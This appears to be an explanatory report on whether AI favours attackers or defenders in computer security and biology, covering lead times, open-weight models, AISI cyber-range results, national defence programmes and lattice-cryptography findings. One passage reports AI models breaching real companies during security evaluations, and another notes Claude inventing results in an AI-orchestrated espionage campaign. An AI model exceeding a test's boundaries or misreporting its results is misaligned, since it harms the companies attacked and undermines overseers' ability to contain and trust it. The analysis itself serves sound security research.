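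Murphy and Stone distinguish companies such as Google, which spend heavily on security and can adapt quickly, from "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and have too few security staff. They explain that neglecting security could be a reasonable gamble when there were many more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them. If AI does much of the criminals' work, they will have time for targets they used to ignore. In the extension, *A* rises for these organisations whether or not their own *p* does.

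Fixes can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, gives an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, run and alter, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. If every fix revealed its flaw in this way, exposure at *p* = 0.5 and an effort of 5 would be 5.0 instead of 3.8, because attackers could use the defenders' discoveries as well as their own against anyone who had not updated.

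Timing matters as well as the final share. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue in which they arrive, wait to be fixed and leave. In its data on more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software, flaws went on causing trouble long after disclosure because fixes were slow to reach users. In simulations with these data, shifting a fixed maintenance budget to where it was most useful cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90%. Slow patching is therefore partly an organisational problem, which defenders may be able to solve without better tools for finding flaws.

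*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds attackers who attract more attackers while a flaw stays open. The expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. For example, suppose that each week attacks on each open flaw grow by 20% and defenders close 30% of the open flaws. Total attacks then change by a factor of 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 each week and die away. If AI raises the growth to 50% and patching stays the same, the factor is 1.05, and attacks increase without limit.

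### Who gets the tool first

Unequal effort changes the results more than any change that keeps the two sides level. If the attacker's effort is 2 and the defenders' is 8, the attacker can expect 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 zero-days. With the figures reversed, the attacker can expect 8 × 0.8 = 6.4, sixteen times as many. The chance of having at least one zero-day is 38% in the first case and 100% in the second.

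A large difference in effort can arise simply because one side gets a new tool earlier. The interval between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' access to it is the defenders' lead time. Suppose that the tools on each side improve steadily, from finding none of the ten flaws to finding all of them, at a rate of one more flaw per month. The attacker's best moment then depends on who is ahead:

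| Position of the defenders | Attacker's effort at the best moment | Defenders' effort | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ahead | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Two months ahead | 4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Level | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Two months behind | 6 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Six months behind | 8 | 2 | 6.4 |

A six-month lead therefore removes most of the dangerous period in the middle, but only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities and the fixes reach users quickly. If each fix takes four months to reach users, the effective lead is only two months, and the attacker's advantage peaks at 1.6 zero-days. If each takes eight months, defenders are effectively two months behind, despite having had the tool first.

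Faster progress widens the gap between these cases. Suppose the tools improve by two flaws a month, with the same lead of six months. The attacker then has 0.9 zero-days instead of 1.6 against defenders who take four months to deliver fixes, but 4.9 instead of 3.6 against those who take eight. Rapid AI progress could therefore make the best-run organisations safer and slow ones more vulnerable.

Attackers have other advantages that the formula omits. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists several, such as choosing whom to strike and when. Defenders also have more bureaucracy and need their systems to stay reliable. For example, a hospital has to check that a fix won't stop its machines from working, while a gang can run an experimental hacking program immediately.

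### How long a lead lasts

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why defenders can expect only a temporary lead. Computer chips get cheaper, and researchers find ways to train models with less computation. Training a program to recognise images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

This lets more people afford a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and lets each developer get a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a model has to reach a certain level before it can break into power stations. The companies that spend most on training build such a model first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. By then the leading companies have better models, which they could use to find and fix the flaws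 that weaker models can exploit.

The lead held by those with the best AI can shrink when performance reaches a ceiling. Once an AI finds every flaw in a program, a better one can't find more, and everyone else catches up. In the original software model the ceiling is harmless, because everyone has found the flaws and the defenders have fixed them. But if half of the installations never receive the fixes, exposure is greatest at the ceiling, because attackers know every flaw in the unpatched installations.

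Leads can also end abruptly. Pilz and colleagues note that if a developer publishes a model's parameters, or spies steal them, people who could never have afforded to train the model can run it. After publishing the parameters, the developer can't recall the copies.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in leading models and becoming widely available. During this time, society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Training a frontier model requires a huge computing cluster, which governments can watch. A fixed capability needs less computing power every year, so keeping it from everyone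 would require increasingly intrusive surveillance. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to investigate anyone with a large garden.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for example by waiting before they release a model's parameters, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising earlier that the capability is coming. Three months' warning before a capability appears gives as much time to prepare as three months' delay afterwards, at least for work that doesn't need the new model itself. Much of the preparation is of this kind, and Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a major attack.

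Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, the best of which was GLM-5.3, trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Other estimates are similar or a little shorter. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the cyber capabilities of a closed model from February. The Decoder reports that a Lyptus Research study found a lag of 5.7 months, and that the length of the hacking tasks AI can do had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. By these figures, open models are about one doubling behind, so when a closed model can do a job that takes a human expert three hours, an open one can do a job that takes an hour and a half.

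The lag also depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tests of particular skills and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lead seems to have shrunk. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, which makes the results better evidence of how the models rank than of what they could do to a well-defended company. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on a test of finding known flaws but trailed two of them in turning flaws into attacks. Defenders may therefore have no lead in some parts of the work.

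In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) doubts that restricting access to the strongest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, still makes sense when freely available ones are so close behind. He is right if the aim is to keep the capability from attackers permanently. But a six-month delay is still valuable if defenders can find and fix most of the important flaws in that time, and close to worthless if fixes take a year.

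The open-weight lag is only a rough measure of defenders' lead time. Some attackers bypass the safeguards on closed models and don't need to wait, while others are slow to adopt new models. Defenders don't automatically get access to developers' newest models. If a company keeps its best model to itself for months, the people who maintain hospital software gain nothing from its lead. Developers can avoid this by giving defenders access first. Even Z.ai, which usually releases its models openly, at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios.

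All of this concerns attackers who use older or weaker models than the defenders. If the most capable model is itself misaligned, or if its owners want to seize power, the attacker has the lead. Defenders would then have older tools and face an opponent who has already found most of the flaws, as in the last row of the table above. Toner says that her argument doesn't cover takeover by AI, and that she is much less confident that adapting over time would work against machines more capable than people. Lead time can still help indirectly, if defenders use earlier and safer models to fix the flaws before such a system exists.

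### Missiles, drone swarms and new kinds of weapon

Offensive-then-defensive scaling depends on defenders being able to cover every point of attack, and on a fully covered point being safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defence probably fails the first condition. Suppose a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles and divides them evenly. Each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a chance *Q* of hitting the ship. If the attacker launches *A* missiles and the ship fires *D* interceptors, the expected number of hits is

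E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Let *P* be 70%, and let every surviving missile hit. With ten missiles and ten interceptors, the ship takes three hits on average. With a hundred of each, it takes thirty. Two interceptors for every missile reduce these averages to 0.9 and 9, but the number of hits still grows in proportion to the size of the battle. A solid wall of interceptors would protect the ship, but they would get in each other's way and might hit friendly forces. More missiles on both sides therefore keep helping the attacker, and the balance doesn't later shift to defence.

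Defence against drone swarms is similar in that each side sends out many small machines and the defender has to destroy the attacker's before they reach the target. But defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements closely and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might therefore cover all the airspace around a ship, in which case larger swarms on both sides would eventually favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. This possibility also matters less if the main defence is guns rather than other drones.

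Biology may also lack a saturation point. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed.

The pattern doesn't cover inventions that change the conflict itself. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, borrow a distinction from the political scientist Samuel Huntington between qualitative changes, which introduce new forms of force, and quantitative changes, which add more of an existing one. Britain's introduction of the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, was a qualitative change, and its later race with Germany to build more dreadnoughts was a quantitative one. Quantitative changes are easier to predict, because nobody has to guess which new tactics people will invent.

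AI will probably bring both kinds of change to computer security. A model that finds twice as many flaws as the last one moves both sides along the same curve, while one that rewrites old programs in a safer form changes the curve. If rewriting reduced a program's flaws from ten to four, defenders would reach saturation at an effort of 4. With ten flaws, the attacker could expect 2.4 zero-days at that level of effort.

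## What has happened in computer security

The ten-flaw model covers only the start of an attack. After finding a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, and then move from the first computer to the ones that hold the money or the secrets. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, install it on every affected computer, and detect intruders who get in anyway. AI has sped up all of the attacker's steps, and it has sped up finding flaws and writing patches about as much for defenders. It has helped far less with installing patches and dealing with intruders.

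| Step | Who takes it | Effect of AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Both sides | Much faster and cheaper |
| Write an exploit | Attackers | Much faster and cheaper |
| Move through a network | Attackers | Automatic in simulations, mostly automatic in some real attacks |
| Write a patch | Defenders | Much faster, with record numbers of patches |
| Install the patch | Defenders | Little change in most organisations |
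| Detect and remove intruders | Defenders | Faster sorting of warnings, but people still approve most risky actions |

### From planted flaws to whole networks

Some of the best early evidence came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for defenders run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. In the final, held in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that worked without human help to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. The contest tested the defender's first two steps, finding and patching flaws, but couldn't show whether anybody would install the patches.

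Withers (2025) judged in *Tipping the Scales*, a September report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that AI's practical effects on computer security were still largely incremental. But AI models' scores on hacking tests were rising fast. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 20% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in February 2025, and the Claude 4 models solved about 55% in May.

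Two months after Withers's report, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each campaign. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, describes how the group divided the work between people and AI. People chose the objectives and set rough limits, while the AI looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through networks and collected data. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators still had to check its output.

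Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users were distinguished by their skill at orchestration, or organising AI systems into a whole operation, and no longer by their technical skill. The sample includes only users Anthropic caught, so it may leave out the most careful attackers.

By April 2026 a model could complete a simulated attack from start to finish. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to get through a small, weakly defended company network that AISI had built as a test. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models beat it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6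 Sol failed every time.

The successful attacks were cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. AISI gave the models only an objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do on its earlier networks.

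A real company would probably have been harder to attack in one important way, because Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff or AI system to respond when something looked wrong. The runs therefore tested all three of the attacker's steps but very little of the defender's last one. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, the patches dated from before September 2026, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Other limits worked against the models. AISI notes that a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could have improved the results, and many real networks are messier and older than this one.

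### Whether defenders had Mythos first

Anthropic kept the full version of Mythos from the public and offered it to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. *The Defenders Window*, a report by the security firm LRQA, puts the number of organisations at roughly 50. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was open to thousands of verified defenders. In July 2026, CPO Magazine reported that the unrestricted versions of Mythos and similar models were still in private testing.

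Fifty organisations can protect many more if their software is widely used. When the maker of an operating system finds and fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including a hospital that has never used Mythos. But nobody in such a programme looks at the booking system that hospital staff wrote fifteen years ago, or notices that the hospital's old X-ray machine is connected to the internet.

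The British government has used frontier models to search its own networks for security flaws. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* quotes an official who said the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. The government planned one project, DROMOS, as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

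Attackers did not wait for Mythos to start using AI. Expert Insights also reports that Google disrupted the first hacking campaign based on a zero-day exploit that AI had developed. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about half a year, so an organisation that gets a capability only when it becomes public has no lead over criminals.

### Tests that reached real companies

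*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Alexander Martin's 2026 article for the news site The Record, reports that in the summer of 2026 AI models got into real-world systems while their developers were putting them through security evaluations. The models belonged to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such evaluations are supposed to stay inside systems set aside for testing. Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

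In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so the incidents are weak evidence of extraordinary skill. They do show that many real systems are easier to enter than AISI's hardest test, and that an AI can cause a real break-in when nobody involved is a criminal.

The incidents also matter for the risk from misaligned AI, although a model can cause one without having a hidden goal. A model instructed to break into a network may fail to recognise where the exercise ends. Whether the model had a hidden goal or made a mistake makes little difference to the company it attacks. Developers who can't keep a hacking test within its boundaries have less reason to be confident that they could contain a system that was trying to escape.

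### More patches, then more attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but in September Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. If AI helped attackers as much as the tests above suggest, one might have expected a wave of attacks by then.

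At the start of November, experts had still not seen the exploitation of software flaws increase in line with the number being fixed (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The article covers the annual review of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency. Its head, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

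Defenders may have found the flaws first, as the ten-flaw model predicts for a side with a good lead. But attackers may also have had more flaws than they could use. If, as Murphy and Stone argue, criminals were short of skilled people rather than of vulnerable companies, then removing a thousand obscure flaws from Linux, or using AI to find a thousand more, would have little effect on crime. An AI that does the work of a trained criminal would have a much larger effect.

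Later events fit this second explanation better. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that criminals and state-sponsored groups were combining publicly available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They were noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. It said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

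The European Commission noticed the first signs of a cyberattack on 22 October. In *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, Martin (2026) writes that the incident reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and leave requests, for more than ten days. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand. It had taken several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption.

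A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall, since some criminals may only have changed tools. A record number of patches shows that developers are finding more flaws, but it doesn't prove that software is safer, because developers may also be writing more code and patches only help if they are installed. The NCSC notes in its review that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a patch already exists. Still, the September finding is no longer reassuring. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to enable more states and criminals to break into computers, and this appears to be happening.

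### Why attack may be easier to automate

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that AI helps attackers much more than defenders. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. "Agentically" refers to AI agents, systems that receive a goal and work out the steps themselves.

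Chismon's first premise is that attackers can easily tell whether an attack has worked, because an exploit either gets into a computer or doesn't. AI does well with such clear signals because it can keep trying without asking anyone whether it has succeeded. Withers adds that developers can use the same signals in training, since a computer can automatically check whether a model has found and exploited a flaw. The Zero Energy runs support Chismon's premise, as AISI set a single goal that a model either reached or didn't.

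The signal is less clear when attackers want to stay hidden. They may not learn that defenders have noticed them until the defenders throw them out, possibly after watching them for weeks. Perhaps this is one reason the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn were so noisy.

Chismon thinks defence often has no clear sign of success. A quiet week may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is inside and nobody has noticed. This is much more of a problem for monitoring a network than for repairing software. After patching a flaw, an AI can rerun the exploit to see whether it still works and run the program's tests to see whether anything else has broken. The systems in DARPA's contest could do so well partly because their results could be checked in this way.

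His third premise is that defenders have to act on the live systems they protect. A bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can cut off a company's staff from their own network, which is the kind of damage the defenders were supposed to prevent, whereas a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. An AI agent that made 1,000 changes a year to a hospital's network and got 99.5% of them right would still make five mistakes. Each might stop the computers on a ward, and the hospital would probably get rid of the agent. A criminal whose agent failed in 99.5% of 1,000 attacks would have broken into five organisations and might consider that a great success.

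Chismon concludes that defenders can't let AI run freely as attackers do, because a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, an adviser's commentary on Chismon's post, Heaton (2026) gives examples from an ordinary firm. Someone has to approve the money for a new server, find a time when the systems can be down for patching, and accept the blame if a firewall change breaks something, and no AI product can do these things for them.

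People may not have to approve every action individually. A hospital could decide in advance that an agent may disconnect any office laptop for an hour but never touch the machines in intensive care. Chismon's own post goes some way towards this with a framework for judging when automation is safe, based on an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting a laptop does well on all five, while replacing the software that every doctor uses to log in does badly on most.

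The argument therefore works best for installing patches and responding to intruders, and worst for finding and fixing flaws before software is released. It is also about the present, since Chismon says that defensive agents aren't ready to rely on yet and that making them safe enough is an unsolved problem, but not that it can't be solved. In its annual review, published six weeks later, the NCSC expects a "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The two views are compatible, because defenders can have the stronger position and still lack the tools, money or permission to use it.

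### Cyber Shield

The British government hopes to make defence faster with a national network of AI agents called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes the plan the NCSC set out in summer 2026. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and "blue" agents would contain break-ins and repair the damage. They would work within limits set by the government, a regulator or the owners of each system. They would also share what they learn, so if an agent at a water company discovered a malicious website, agents at hospitals and banks could block it almost immediately.

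The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will provide the platform and threat information, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents. A separate £70 million centre will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. These sums are modest for such a large task. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that organisations worldwide would spend $213 billion on cyber defence in 2025.

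Chismon's argument supports starting with detection and blocking. If an agent wrongly blocks a website, someone can unblock it, whereas a failed update to a power station's control software may be much harder to undo. But a shared national system can repeat the same mistake across many companies. If a thousand companies wrongly blocked their payment providers at the same moment, the result would be a national emergency rather than a few hours' disruption at one company. Withers warns against relying too heavily on AI defences and centralising them too much.

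Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly liked the aim but doubted that most organisations could keep up. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio expects old equipment and slow patching to stop defenders from working at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asked what would happen to the flaws a national scanner found, since a list of a million problems helps only if somebody fixes them. Michael Jepson, who tests companies' defences at CybaVerse, often finds weak passwords and badly configured systems rather than unpatched software. A red agent could find many of these faults, but the organisation would still have to correct them.

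### Proofs and safer code

Cyber Shield would help organisations live with flawed software. The alternative is to write software with fewer flaws, which would matter more if search alone can't remove them. Withers thinks complex software, as currently developed, has an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws. If he is right, defenders may never reach saturation, and attackers may keep benefiting from better search tools for a long time.

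Google has shown that a well-equipped company can use AI to find software flaws before release. Murphy and Stone describe how, in 2024, it used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a very widely used database program. The developers fixed the flaw before the affected version reached the public, so users had no patch to install and attackers had no chance to exploit it.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and mustn't do. A tester might send ten thousand requests to a hospital's records system and check that none shows one patient's file to another, whereas a proof covers every possible request.

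Proofs of this kind have required too much work for most software. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes about 20 person-years of work to verify 8,700 lines of code, the core of a small operating system. A modern web browser has millions of lines, and programmers change it constantly.

AI could reduce the work of proving that software is correct, because proofs have the clear signal of success that Chismon finds missing elsewhere in defence. A proof-checking program either accepts a proof or rejects it. A model can make ten thousand attempts overnight without disrupting any system in use, and the people responsible need to trust only the checker. AI could also translate old programs into languages that prevent common memory errors. Attackers would gain little from either use.

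A proof about software is only as reliable as its specification and assumptions. Someone might prove that a hospital's records system shows files only to users who enter the right password, but this won't help if a doctor's password is easy to guess or the hospital keeps running the old version. The companies best able to adopt verified software are also the ones that already patch quickly, so verified software may, at least at first, widen the security gap between them and everyone else.

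### Well-run and neglected systems

Most disagreements about whether AI favours attackers or defenders in computer security are easier to resolve once the defender is specified. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict. He considers how AI might affect each one and finds that it strengthens some of the arguments, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged.

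Several of the defenders' advantages on Lohn's list help only defenders who use them. For example, defenders can observe their own networks and shape the digital environment in which an attack takes place. A bank with an overnight security team does both, but a small manufacturer that doesn't know how many computers it owns does neither, and AI can't help it watch machines that nobody has listed. Two other advantages, that attackers need time and must get through every layer of defence, shrink if a $168 run can get through a hardened network in 15 hours.

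Withers argues that even a careful organisation might struggle, because the best AI results increasingly depend on running a model for a long time, which costs money. If a thorough search of one program cost $10,000, for example, a company with 1,000 programs would have to pay $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick five and pay $50,000. Older security tools, such as virus scanners, didn't have this problem because they cost almost nothing to run on one more computer.

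The comparison is less bad for defenders when they share software. If 10,000 companies use the same program, its developer can spend $10,000 searching it once for flaws, or a dollar per company. The price of any given level of AI capability is also falling quickly. Withers's worry therefore applies mainly to programs and configurations that are unique to one organisation, and to cases where the newest and most expensive model finds flaws that last year's can't.

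Neglected organisations often lack even basic protections. In a 2025 British government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, only 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. By contrast, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

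Criminals often left poorly secured targets alone because attacks cost more than they earned. Suppose a skilled criminal needs $5,000 worth of time to attack a small firm, has a 10% chance of success, and can extort $20,000. The attack would bring in $2,000 on average, so the criminal doesn't attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,500, even if the AI is no better at breaking in than the criminal was. At a cost of $168, the attack would be profitable on average even with a 1% chance of success.

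The risk of being caught, as well as cost, has held criminals back. Murphy and Stone point out that the police have often caught hackers by recognising their personal habits, such as how they design exploits or reuse old code. An attack carried out by AI may show fewer of these habits. Murphy and Stone expect neglected firms to spend more on security eventually, but mostly after attackers have hurt them.

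Some of these firms are important. Lohn notes that state and local bodies control much of America's critical infrastructure, and that its systems are numerous, varied and difficult to defend well. A water company may have a budget closer to a small manufacturer's than to Google's. If AI widens the gap between well-run and neglected systems, those of many hospitals, councils and water companies may be among the neglected ones.

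### When there is nothing to patch

The difference between good and bad defenders matters less when the flaw is in the encryption they both use. Encryption keeps messages secret by making attackers solve a mathematical problem that is believed to be too hard. If someone finds an easy way to solve that problem, every program that relies on its difficulty becomes insecure at once, even programs proven to implement the encryption correctly.

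Replacing an encryption method takes years. Experts have to agree on a new one, and then both ends of every connection have to adopt it, including bank cards, cars and satellites that are hard to update. Even a perfect replacement doesn't protect messages that an attacker copied before the switch. Michele Mosca (2018), in *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers*, offers a simple test. If the years that information must stay secret plus the years that the switch will take exceed the time until someone can break the old method, it is already too late to protect some of the information. For example, if a medical record must stay private for 20 years and its system takes 8 years to convert, the old encryption has to hold for 28 years.

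Governments have begun switching to new encryption methods because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. Many of the new methods rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and on problems such as finding the shortest distance between two points of the grid. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting results in lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. The Record reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs.

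The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is between the time a fast method takes and the time a hopelessly slow one takes. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, a fast method might need *n*³ steps, or about a billion, while a hopelessly slow one might need 2ⁿ, a number with more than 300 digits. A typical quasi-polynomial method needs *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, which is 1,024¹⁰ or 2¹⁰⁰ steps. This is still far too many for any computer, but few enough that later improvements are a concern.

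The attack applies only to lattices with a particular structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the lattice methods that the United States has adopted as standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue the switch. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

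Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government about weaknesses, still secret, that their models had found in cryptography now in use. The Record (December 2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reports that these are separate from the lattice papers. The secret findings led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

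The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

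There is a good case for keeping the details secret for a while. With an ordinary flaw, a developer can prepare a patch in private and publish both together. Here, publishing the details would show attackers what to do years before most users could protect themselves. But secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. If rivals had a 5% chance of finding it each month, the chance that it remained secret would be 54% after one year and 16% after three, and a full switch may well take longer than three years.

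Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause at two American companies would delay their findings without stopping anyone else's. It would also delay results like the three papers that give better reason to trust some of the replacements. Her argument is strongest if foreign governments or other companies have models nearly as good. If the leading companies are far ahead in this field, a short pause would give defenders useful time, provided they used it to replace the old encryption.

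## What has happened in biology

Many researchers think that biology favours attackers because defences take longer to deploy than in software, and that AI could increase the attackers' advantage. A developer can send a software fix to a billion users within days, but closing a weakness in the human immune system requires designing, testing, mass-producing and administering a vaccine. The largest experiment so far found that AI gave beginners little benefit, but it used models that are now outdated.

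### Advisers and design tools

General models such as Claude advise researchers by explaining papers, planning experiments and suggesting why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are specialised models that work directly on proteins or genes. For example, a researcher can use one to generate candidate proteins that might stick to a tumour.

A beginner gains more from an adviser than from a design tool, because a list of candidate proteins is useless to someone who can't tell which are worth making. The reverse may be true for an expert. In September 2025 scientists reported using AI to design whole genomes for new bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Many of the designs worked in the laboratory, and some outperformed natural relatives.

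The two kinds of system increasingly work together, because a general model can operate a design tool and explain its output. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) already described general-purpose AI as lowering some barriers to biological weapons for both novices and experts. It also warned that much of the key evidence is secret and that the law often forbids realistic tests.

### Why biology seems to favour attackers

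A contagious pathogen copies itself, so the attacker does no further work after the first day, while defenders may have to reach almost everybody. If 100 people catch a new virus and the number of infections doubles every five days, there are 6,400 infections after 30 days, about 410,000 after 60 and about 105 million after 100. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home or become immune.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology. He thinks much of the damage from a biological attack would be done before defenders could organise detection, treatment and vaccination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It cites one study suggesting that offence has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage, and it treats how to shift the balance towards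 defence as an open question.

Any such advantage helps with mass killing more than with conquest. Attackers also need laboratory skill and materials, and they risk infecting themselves. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but Amodei notes that it was unable to make or obtain a contagious agent. He adds that people with the necessary skill usually have careers and a lot to lose. He mainly fears that AI will give the skill to people who have the motive.

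Sceptics point out that people with the skill to carry out a biological attack have rarely done so. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

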